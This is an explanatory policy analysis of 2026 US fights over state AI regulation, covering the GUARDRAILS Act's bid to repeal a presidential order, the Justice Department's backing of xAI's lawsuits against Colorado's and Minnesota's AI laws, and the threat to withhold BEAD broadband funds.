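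Neither case is much of a precedent for the politics of the GUARDRAILS Act, because Congress did not need the signature of the president whose order it was cancelling. Bush had left office by 1993, and the petroleum order was more than 90 years old. Richards explains that Congress rarely repeals a sitting president's order because a president who wants the order gone can revoke it himself, and one who wants to keep it can veto the repeal. He cites a 1999 study that counted 239 executive orders modified or repealed by Congress up to then, and another that put the share modified at less than 4%.

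Congress has more often restricted funding for executive orders. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order providing for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service agency. At least a dozen spending laws between 1997 and 2009 prohibited the agency's successor from using funds to establish one. A 2009 law also barred spending "to implement, administer, or enforce" one section of an order by President George W. Bush. Markey uses the same three verbs, and Beyer's bill adds "carry out."

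### What each clause would do

The "no force or effect" clause would release agencies from the order's instructions. For example, the Commerce Department would no longer have to publish a list of onerous laws, and the FTC chairman would no longer have to issue a policy statement. But an agency may still choose to do the work, because its head is usually someone the president picked, and the president can still ask for it informally.

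The spending clause addresses that case. Nearly everything an agency does costs federal money, if only for salaries, so a ban on funds is in effect a ban on the activity. The ban applies to all agencies and has no exceptions or transition period. As Legisletter reads the House bill, programs that agencies had already started under the order would also have to stop if they relied on federal money.

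The bill's effect then depends on what counts as carrying out "that Executive order". Three hypothetical cases show how much this matters. The answers are inferences from the bill's wording, which no court has interpreted.

The NTIA, which runs the BEAD program, might publish a notice that makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds and cites section 5(a) of the order as its reason. If the GUARDRAILS Act then became law, the agency could no longer rely on section 5(a), and any staff time spent applying the notice would be money spent carrying out the order. A state that lost funds this way would have a strong case. The bill does not expressly withdraw notices that agencies issued before it passed, so the NTIA might argue that an old one still stands. But agency staff would have to do some work to turn a state down under an old notice, and the spending clause would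 probably prevent that too.

If the NTIA issued the same notice but deleted every reference to the order and relied only on the BEAD broadband statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), the "no force or effect" clause would not affect the notice, because it would not depend on the order. Section 9 of the order leaves agencies' statutory authority unchanged, and the GUARDRAILS Act does not reduce it either.

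A state could still invoke the spending clause by arguing that the NTIA is carrying out the order under another name. It might cite identical wording, suspicious timing or internal emails as evidence. The agency would reply that it is carrying out an act of Congress. The bill has no test for distinguishing the two, and a judge would probably prefer to ask whether the broadband statute allows the NTIA to punish a state for its AI laws. States can already raise that question without the GUARDRAILS Act because, as Richards notes, courts can set aside what an agency does under an executive order if it is inconsistent with the governing statute.

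**A new order with a different title.** Finally, suppose Trump signs a new order the day after the bill passes, with the same nine sections but the title "Securing American Leadership in AI". The GUARDRAILS Act identifies its target by title and date, so on a plain reading neither of its clauses would cover the new order. Trump would not have to call it an executive order, because the Justice Department's view is that a presidential directive's legal effect depends on its substance.

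States could argue that Congress had rejected the policy and that Trump was therefore acting at the "lowest ebb" of his power. This argument is weak, though not hopeless, because Congress would have rejected one document without forbidding agencies to withhold grants over AI laws or the Attorney General to challenge those laws.

Better drafting could close much of the gap. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn a new federal regulation and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. Beyer could have borrowed the language of that bar. He could also have prohibited the conduct itself without mentioning the order, for example by forbidding the NTIA to consider a state's AI laws when it distributes BEAD money. That would settle all three cases for broadband. But it would also have made the bill longer and added more to disagree about, and the bill was evidently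 meant to be simple, since the draft was ready in a day.

### What the bill leaves alone

Despite its name, the GUARDRAILS Act contains no rules for AI. It sets no safety standard, creates no regulator and puts no duty on any company. If it passed, a developer in a state without AI laws would have the same obligations as before.

The GUARDRAILS Act would relieve states of some federal pressure, but it would give them no new power, since the order never took any away. A state AI law that violates the First Amendment or unlawfully burdens interstate commerce would be just as vulnerable in court after the repeal.

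The bill does not stop Congress from preempting state AI laws, and it could not, because one Congress cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. Members who vote to repeal the order could also vote to preempt every state AI law.

### The path to law

To become law, the bill would have to get out of committee, pass both chambers and be either signed by Trump or passed again over his veto. If the committee chair is unwilling to move it, House members can force a vote with a discharge petition signed by a majority of the chamber, which is 218 members in a full House. The bill had 36 supporters in June, counting Beyer, and one of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton of the District of Columbia, is a delegate who can't vote on the floor.

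Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by filibuster. Democrats and their independent allies have 47 seats in the current Senate, so they would need 13 Republicans. The July 2025 vote, in which 99 senators struck the moratorium, is weak evidence that those Republicans can be found, because the senators were rejecting a ban that Congress itself would have imposed and that even its author had given up on. Republicans who voted for the GUARDRAILS Act would be rebuking a president of their own party by name, and none has offered to do so.

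Democrats will take control of the Senate in January after gaining nine seats in the midterms. They will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, according to Mesa (2026) in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. A simple majority could change the filibuster rule, but the party is divided over doing so, as Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* Chuck Schumer, who kept the Democratic leadership on December 1, has not committed either way. His challenger, Van Hollen, a cosponsor of Markey's bill, wanted to abolish the rule.

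Budget reconciliation is the other way around the filibuster, but a clause canceling a president's instructions to his own agencies would very likely violate the Byrd Rule. A provision limited to BEAD money might have a better chance, as Cruz's moratorium did after he tied it to broadband funds.

Any of these routes would send the bill to Trump. He has not publicly promised to veto it, but he seems very unlikely to sign it. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. In the new Senate, that would take every Democrat and 11 Republicans. For the same reason, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that even the most sweeping change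 to the filibuster might achieve little before 2029.

A rider on a spending bill is more promising. The president cannot veto one line of a bill, so Trump would have to accept the rider or reject the whole package and risk a government shutdown. On the day Markey introduced his bill, he also filed it as an amendment to the appropriations package then before the Senate, and he said he would push for a vote on it as part of any spending legislation. House and Senate rules generally keep new legislation out of spending bills but allow limits on how the money may be used. Markey's bill is worded as a funding ban, so it can be included, while a clause voiding the executive order would face a procedural objection.

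Spending bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a rider would have to survive negotiations with Republicans. It would normally last only one budget year, which is why Congress had to keep repeating the ban on the Legal Examining Unit. The order itself would remain in place, and agencies could resume carrying it out as soon as a spending bill passed without the rider.

H.R. 8031 and S. 4216 have about four weeks left. All pending bills die when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them with new numbers and new lists of cosponsors. In the Senate, at least, the bill would go to a committee with a Democratic chair. The committee's senior Democrat is Maria Cantwell, who led the fight against the moratorium in 2025.

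## The Justice Department's court challenges in Colorado and Minnesota

A lawsuit is the order's most direct tool against a state law because a judge can block its enforcement. In 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok, in two lawsuits against states. In April it joined xAI's case against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, the only state law that the order names. In August it backed the company against Minnesota, which had banned software that makes fake nude images of real people.

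### What Colorado's SB 24-205 required

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, no state had passed a broader law on how businesses use AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The Colorado law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make such decisions or are a substantial factor in them, such as software that ranks job applicants.

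Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The statute defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. Hiring software treats women differently if it marks them down for being women. Software that marks down everyone with a career gap may still reject more women than men, even without using sex as a factor. Most of the Justice Department's case is about this second kind of effect, differential impact.

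Developers also had to tell deployers, the public and the state attorney general how they evaluated and reduced the risk of discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, complete impact assessments and review their systems every year, and tell people when a system was involved in a consequential decision about them. The law exempted AI that a company used to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

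The law had few enthusiastic defenders in Colorado's government. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, both Democrats, had warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would hurt the technology sector. The patchwork is also Trump's first complaint in the order. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on amendments and instead postponed the law, most recently to June 30, 2026.

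### From xAI's suit to a new law

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver to block SB 24-205 before it took effect. The company already had a similar case against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge had refused to block that law while the case went on, and xAI had appealed.

The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on April 24, and the court agreed. The department relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2. The provision lets the attorney general intervene in federal lawsuits alleging a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is "of general public importance". xAI's complaint included an equal protection claim, and the acting attorney general signed the certificate.

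The intervention appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December 2025 order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Litigation Task Force was behind it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. The statement, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), instead quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions. But the department's lawyers cited the order's policy in their complaint, so they were at least carrying out its aims.

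The case then paused almost immediately. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. In return, xAI agreed not to make that request until Weiser finished writing rules under the law. The two sides and the Justice Department asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might soon amend or replace the law. The court agreed on April 27, according to Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*.

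Colorado legislators replaced the state's AI law with SB 26-189. Polis signed it on May 14, and companies must comply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as regulating automated decision-making technology and shifting the focus from the technology itself to its real-world outcomes. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the old law was still at the center of a federal proposal against state AI rules in July, two months after its repeal.

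The lawsuit was still open in October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser had by then scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules for the new law, and that enforcement was on hold. Mills says the hold covers the new law, but the April motion that Gibson summarizes mentioned only SB 24-205. If the April agreement still governs the case, xAI will not ask for an injunction until Weiser finishes his rules, so a constitutional ruling before January looks unlikely.

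The courts may never rule on SB 24-205. Federal courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot because they have nothing left to block. The main exception comes from a 1993 Supreme Court case in which Jacksonville, Florida, had replaced a program that reserved city contracts for minority-owned businesses. The Court let the challenge continue because the new program disadvantaged the plaintiffs in the same fundamental way. xAI and the Justice Department would have to show that SB 26-189 does the same harm as SB 24-205. A law about outcomes could still meet that test if the outcomes include statistical gaps between groups.

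### The Equal Protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause forbids a state to treat people differently because of their race or sex without a strong justification. The department argued that SB 24-205 made companies discriminate deliberately in order to prevent unintentional discrimination. If a hiring program unintentionally recommended proportionally fewer candidates from one racial group, the department said, the developer and the employer would be liable on "statistics alone" and could protect themselves only by building race into the model and recalibrating it until the gap closed. Because candidates compete for the same jobs, favoring some because of their race would mean rejecting others for the same reason.

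Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Weiser's office declined to comment on the intervention. Because of the pause, the state did not have to answer in court, but the statute and earlier cases suggest what it could have said.

One reply is that the law required reasonable care, not equal results. An employer could often meet that duty by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job, such as the career gap, without looking at any candidate's race or sex. The law also covered only "unlawful" impacts, which suggests that legislators meant to adopt the limits of existing discrimination law.

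Colorado could also have pointed out that the Supreme Court has recognized liability for unintentional disparate impact in employment since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and that Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. If preventing such an impact is itself unconstitutional discrimination, that federal law is open to the same challenge. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that possibility in a 2009 case about a firefighters' exam, writing separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is consistent with equal protection.

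The Court came closest to answering in 2015, when it upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because plaintiffs under that act must show more than a statistical gap. It warned that liability for a gap alone might raise serious constitutional questions. The department's phrase "statistics alone" closely matches that warning. The department's claim about SB 24-205 therefore depends largely on whether the law imposed liability for a statistical gap alone, and the law's duty of reasonable care suggests that it did not.

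The department made a separate claim about the diversity exemption, which it said authorized deliberate discrimination. Its lawyers read the exemption broadly. In the passages that Proskauer quotes, they describe it as covering discrimination meant "to increase diversity" and leave out the words about expanding a pool. That omission matters because advertising a job more widely is different from choosing whom to hire. Colorado could also argue that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, not private companies, and that a state is not usually responsible for private conduct it merely declines to prohibit. But the Supreme Court has made exceptions, as in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), when it struck down a California measure that protected landlords' and home sellers' right to discriminate because the measure encouraged them to do so. This claim may be the stronger of the two if a court reads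 the exemption as broadly as the department does.

Neither claim would help much against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because those laws require developers to disclose and report safety risks but do not require anyone to correct disparities between groups.

### xAI's First Amendment argument

xAI's free speech claim could reach further. The company says that it built Grok to follow evidence and reason without political bias, and that Colorado would force it to promote the state's views instead. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes the company's charge that the law tries to put "the State’s preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". To comply, xAI argued, it might have to retrain Grok, add restrictions or change the weight it gives to different training data. It also objected to the required disclosures as compelled speech.

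xAI has a useful precedent in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held in that case that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because designing them was expression. If Grok's answers are xAI's expression, the company can argue that Colorado may not dictate them either.

The obvious reply is that SB 24-205 regulated the use of AI in decisions. Grok could generate any opinion about race or sex in conversation, and the law would matter only when someone used its output as a substantial factor in a decision such as whom to hire. In 2006 the Supreme Court explained that a ban on discriminatory hiring is still a law about conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A score that a model assigns to a job application resembles the employer's decision more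 than a wedding website.

The disclosure claim is harder to dismiss. Courts give states some room to require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial disclosures. xAI could argue that a report on a model's risk of "algorithmic discrimination" is neither factual nor uncontroversial, because companies and the state disagree about what the term covers. A ruling for xAI on that point might also help challengers of laws outside Colorado, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though a report on how a developer tests for cyberattacks is easier to defend as factual.

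xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, because it left terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system" too loosely defined. Juries apply a standard of reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases all the time, so that term is an unpromising target.

### The interstate commerce argument

The order lists the interstate commerce theory first among the legal grounds it suggests to the task force, but the Justice Department did not use it in Colorado. Cooper and colleagues observed that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states, and Barnes & Thornburg described the complaint as based only on equal protection.

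The theory rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. The clearest violation is a law that favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors. SB 24-205 applied equally to companies from Colorado and from other states, so xAI needed one of two harder arguments.

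xAI first argued that Colorado was regulating the rest of the country, since the law covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. It then relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The company said it might have to retrain its models nationwide for speculative benefits.

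*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes both arguments harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers there. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court noted that many ordinary state laws affect behavior in other states.

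The decision on *Pike* was much closer. Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' claim, but for different reasons. Some thought judges cannot sensibly weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit such as animal welfare, and some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four would have let the claim go ahead. Six justices still accepted that courts may weigh the burdens of an evenhanded law, so xAI may still have a case under *Ross*, but it would need strong evidence.

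The evidence would have to show that a developer cannot easily offer different versions in different states. A pork company can sell compliant meat to California and other meat elsewhere. Retraining a large model for one state may be far more expensive, but xAI would have to prove that it could not comply more cheaply, for example by refusing to let Colorado employers use Grok for hiring. Its later case in Minnesota may not help, because the company said there that it would limit its service for users in that state, according to MPR News (2026). Switching off an image editor is simpler than retraining a model, but it shows that xAI can treat one state differently.

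The department did not explain why it left the theory out. One likely reason is *Ross*, and another is that the statute it used to enter the case concerns equal protection. The omission also made little difference, because xAI had already made the commerce argument and the judge would have had to consider it.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person. That means adding an intimate body part that the original image did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable viewer to believe that it belongs to that person. The maximum penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. Fortune (2026) noted that, unlike most deepfake laws,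 Minnesota's punishes the company that provides the tool.

Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it. The legislators had heard from three women who said a trusted friend had used pictures of them and dozens of others to make pornographic images. They also received an estimate that users of a newly launched image tool had created about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, identifies the tool as Grok.

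xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping such images and says that its own rules already forbid them. Its complaint is that the law is too broad, because it has no exceptions for consent, art or parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," the company's lawyer Robert Dunn told the judge. xAI also argued that a company would be liable even if it neither knew of the image nor intended it. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, shared some of the concerns about the law's wording.

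The state replied that the law regulates a tool, not speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses an analogy from a 2024 appeals court decision, comparing nudification software to lock picks for breaking into a bookstore. It argues that selling the picks is not expression just because the thief wants to read. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users whose conduct the company says it prohibits, and that a law with so many plainly valid applications, such as to images of child sexual abuse, should not be struck down entirely because of a few doubtful ones.

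That last argument is probably the state's best. The claim that the law does not regulate content is less convincing, because a company has to look at what an image shows to tell whether it has broken the law.

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than Congress, whose Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. It also warned that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that could hold back the AI industry during a race with foreign adversaries. But *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department did not ask the judge to block the law.

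The comparison with federal law does not show preemption. A state may usually go further than Congress unless Congress has ruled that out or the two laws conflict, and a company can comply with both by removing reported images within 48 hours and preventing its software from making them. The comparison is more useful to xAI's free speech claim. If a court applies strict scrutiny, Minnesota must show that no less restrictive measure would work, and xAI can cite the federal law as such a measure. Minnesota answers that removal comes too late, after an image has already spread.

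Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, which "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", and that the public interest favored the state. He left the First Amendment question for later (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

xAI appealed the same day and soon did better. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such relief, so the order is a mildly bad sign for Minnesota.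 It is impossible to tell whether the department's filing had any influence.

The filing also tests the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting children. Minnesota defends its ban largely as a measure against child sexual abuse material. The department supported a company that was trying to block the law, though it did not call the law unconstitutional. The child safety exemption in section 8(b) does not cover the department's work in court.

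### Joining a case and filing a statement of interest

The department's position was much stronger in Colorado than in Minnesota. As an intervenor, it is a party to the Colorado case and has filed its own complaint. It can present evidence, ask the judge to block the law, and appeal if it loses. The Civil Rights Act entitles it to the same relief as if it had started the case itself.

A statement of interest only gives the court the government's opinion. The Justice Department files it under another statute, 28 U.S.C. 517, which lets the attorney general send a department lawyer to attend to the interests of the United States in any pending case. The department does not become a party, so it cannot appeal, and the judge can ignore its opinion.

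xAI's choice of claims may explain the difference. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, part of a website that tracks challenges to state AI laws, lists only First Amendment claims in Minnesota. Without an equal protection claim, the department could not use the provision that had let it into the Colorado case. It might have asked to intervene under the ordinary court rules, but a judge could have refused.

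### The two task forces

Reports on the xAI cases mention no suit started by the AI Litigation Task Force itself against a state over an AI law. The department has sued states directly over other subjects. In May 2026 it sued Minnesota over the state's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and separately over a climate dispute.

In November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The name uses the administration's new term for AI. Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the department had told employees a month earlier to use the term in most circumstances, including in court. The new group has a different purpose from the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White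 House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

The new task force's early work also suggests that, for now, it adds to the older group rather than replacing it. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, in coordination with the new task force, on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. The guidance concerns misconduct by companies rather than overreach by states. But "civil enforcement" is broad enough to include suits against states, so the new task force may eventually coordinate the older group's cases.

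### What repeal would change

The GUARDRAILS Act would remove the instruction behind the AI Litigation Task Force and bar the department from spending money to carry it out. The task force exists only to challenge state AI laws under the order, so it would probably have to disband. Its lawyers could still do much the same work in the Civil Rights Division or the Civil Division. Both divisions predate the task force, and their heads spoke for the department in the Colorado case.

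The department's filings could also survive the bill's passage. Its authority to intervene in Colorado comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and its claims come from the Fourteenth Amendment, so the department's lawyers could delete their references to the order and keep the rest of the complaint. Colorado could still invoke the bill's spending clause, but a judge would probably accept that the department was enforcing the Constitution under a statute that Congress had left in place.

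The order does affect which cases the department looks for. The intervention statute covers only suits filed by someone else that allege discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so it would not ordinarily apply to a suit over a transparency law like SB 53. To challenge such a law, the department would have to file another statement of interest or sue the state itself.

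The Justice Department's power to sue directly is less secure. In its climate complaint, *United States v. Minnesota* (2026), the department relied partly on the government's "sovereign and parens patriae interests". Parens patriae refers to the government's interest in protecting the public. The department cited *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down parts of a state immigration law because they conflicted with federal statutes. Congress has passed no general AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. And in 1980 a federal appeals court held that the attorney general could not sue Philadelphia over violations of residents' Fourteenth Amendment rights without a statute that allowed it. The December 2025 order cannot substitute for either kind of statute, so repealing it would not further weaken the department's power to sue.

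Repeal would not affect xAI, which started both cases and can continue them without the government. In Minnesota, it has already obtained a hold on the law during its appeal, and its free speech claim there does not depend on the order. To keep the Justice Department out of such cases, Congress would have to say so directly, for example by forbidding the department to spend money on challenges to state AI laws.

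## Federal money, the Commerce Department's list and the broadband grants

A lawsuit can block only one state law at a time, and only if a judge agrees. The administration could pressure many states at once by withholding money, and a state that gave in would drop its law before any court had ruled on it. The December 2025 order's main funding threat was to bar states whose AI laws the Commerce Department listed as onerous from receiving non-deployment funds from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. Those funds came to about $21 billion, or half of the program.

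### Where the $21 billion came from

So much money is left over because the Trump administration changed the program's bidding rules in June 2025, six months before the order. The NTIA made states take new bids and let satellite companies compete for areas that states had earlier approved for fiber-optic cable, according to Phillips Lytle's *Executive Order Issued to Restrict State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Arielle Roth, who heads the NTIA, credits the savings to the new focus on the cheapest option, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

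Besides rural networks, Congress allowed states to spend BEAD money on connecting community institutions, mapping broadband coverage, wiring apartment buildings and running programs that help people get online. The statute also permits "any use determined necessary" by the NTIA to further the program's goals. At the agency's listening sessions in the spring of 2026, speakers asked for help with the cost of service, devices and digital skills, and the NTIA highlighted interest in modernizing 911 systems.

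In November 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, House Democrats were already arguing that the administration would break the BEAD law by withholding the leftover funds (Cole, 2025, *NTIA Can't Block BEAD's Nondeployment Funds, Dems Say*).

### The missing list and the missing notice

The Commerce Department's list and the NTIA's notice were both due on March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on April 24 that neither had come out. A White House official promised more progress "in the weeks and months ahead", and the Commerce Department did not respond. One online wiki mistakenly gives the March 11 deadline as the date the list appeared.

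Days before the deadline, the NTIA had said it was "taking additional time" to review comments from its listening sessions. It was due to publish both general guidance on how states could use the leftover money and the notice about AI laws that month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan for the money within two months. In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer". On September 4 the agency said the guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Neither the guidance nor the AI notice had been published by September 29, when Roll Call ran *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

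Neither the list nor the notice had appeared publicly by early December, almost nine months after the deadline. The FCC chairman's 90-day deadline runs from the list's publication, so the 90 days had not begun.

Roth has not ruled out the AI condition. At the June hearing, Doris Matsui, one of the House members leading the GUARDRAILS Act, asked her about it. Roth said that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that the NTIA had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She promised the result would comply with the law.

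Neither official has explained why the work, which mostly involves reading state laws, is so far past its deadline. Axios pointed out that agencies had little time to come up with novel policies that would survive in court. Politics may be another reason, though that is a guess. Texas and Utah, both run by Republicans, have AI laws of their own, so the department would have to either penalize political allies or explain why only Democratic states were on its list.

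The delay has hurt states whether or not they regulate AI. Pope (2026) reported in September, in *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects*, that state broadband offices could not spend the money without the guidance. Six senators wrote to the NTIA that month to ask for it, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Some lawmakers had feared that the department would return the money to the Treasury, but Lutnick told a Senate hearing in February that he would spend it as the statute requires. It is unclear how much the AI condition has contributed to the delay. The NTIA could have published the guidance alone and dealt with AI later.

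The amount at risk is also shrinking. On September 3 the NTIA announced that states could propose more construction to serve homes and businesses that were missing from earlier maps or whose builders had defaulted under other programs. The agency did not say how much this would cost. Money spent on construction is no longer non-deployment money, so the penalty in section 5(a) of the order would not apply to it.

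Section 5(b) told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, but none is publicly known to have attached one.

### What California could lose

California is at greater risk from the list than most states because of SB 53 and Trump's remarks at the signing. The state's BEAD funding is about $1.86 billion, according to a resolution before its utilities commission, the CPUC. The construction plan that the NTIA approved in July 2026 awards $1.42 billion of that to connect 270,571 homes and businesses, according to the trade publication Fierce Network. California could lose the remaining $440 million or so, about 24% of the total, under section 5(a).

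The NTIA's review increased the amount of California's money exposed to the AI condition, though nothing suggests that the agency intended this. The plan California submitted in December 2025 would have spent $1.58 billion on 338,564 locations and left about $280 million unspent. The state revised the plan in response to the agency's requests, and the approved version covers about 68,000 fewer locations and leaves $160 million more exposed to the condition.

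The remainder could still shrink if a new construction round uses part of it, or grow if companies give up their awards. SpaceX, which was to receive about $22 million in California, has declined its BEAD awards and wants to serve the locations at no cost, according to *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026).

By the June hearing, the NTIA had approved every state's construction plan except California's and Illinois's. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, found it "a little hard to believe" that two of the bluest states were last. Roth denied holding California to a different standard. Trump had named both states when he complained about onerous AI laws, but he had also named New York, whose plan the agency had already approved, so AI laws don't obviously explain the wait.

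### Whether the condition would be lawful

According to Phillips Lytle, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, threatened to sue when the draft order leaked in November 2025. A suit over broadband money would probably be premature until the NTIA issues a notice. If it does, the states have several arguments, some much stronger than others.

Congress may attach conditions to grants, even on subjects it could not regulate directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The Court said a condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are agreeing to and must relate to the purpose of the spending. It must not require states to violate the Constitution, and the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

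Congress wrote the condition in *Dole*, but it has written none about AI into the BEAD statute, and an agency cannot use a spending power that Congress has not given it. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for San Francisco against an earlier Trump order to withhold grants from sanctuary jurisdictions, because Congress had not authorized the condition. Matsui made this argument to Roth in June, saying of Congress, "It did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." The Senate also rejected Ted Cruz's moratorium, which would have tied BEAD money to state AI laws. That helps the states a little, though courts are wary of reading much into failed proposals.

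The administration's best reply rests on the NTIA's power to approve "any use determined necessary". For uses in that category, such as 911 systems, a state has no claim to the money until the agency agrees. Under the statute, the NTIA also decides whether a state's proposed use of funds is in the public interest. The agency could argue that new networks need customers, that AI services will attract them, and that state laws that hold back AI therefore weaken the networks the program is building. Roth's remark about a symbiotic relationship sounds like an early version of this argument.

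The NTIA's power to judge how a state would use the money does not easily extend to banning whole states from funding. A plan to give tablets to retirees is no worse because the state also makes AI developers publish safety frameworks. The catch-all category lets the agency add uses to those Congress listed, but it does not mention disqualifying a state from the listed ones, such as mapping and adoption programs. The agency would have a stronger legal case if it refused to fund only the extra uses, but that would give it less leverage over states.

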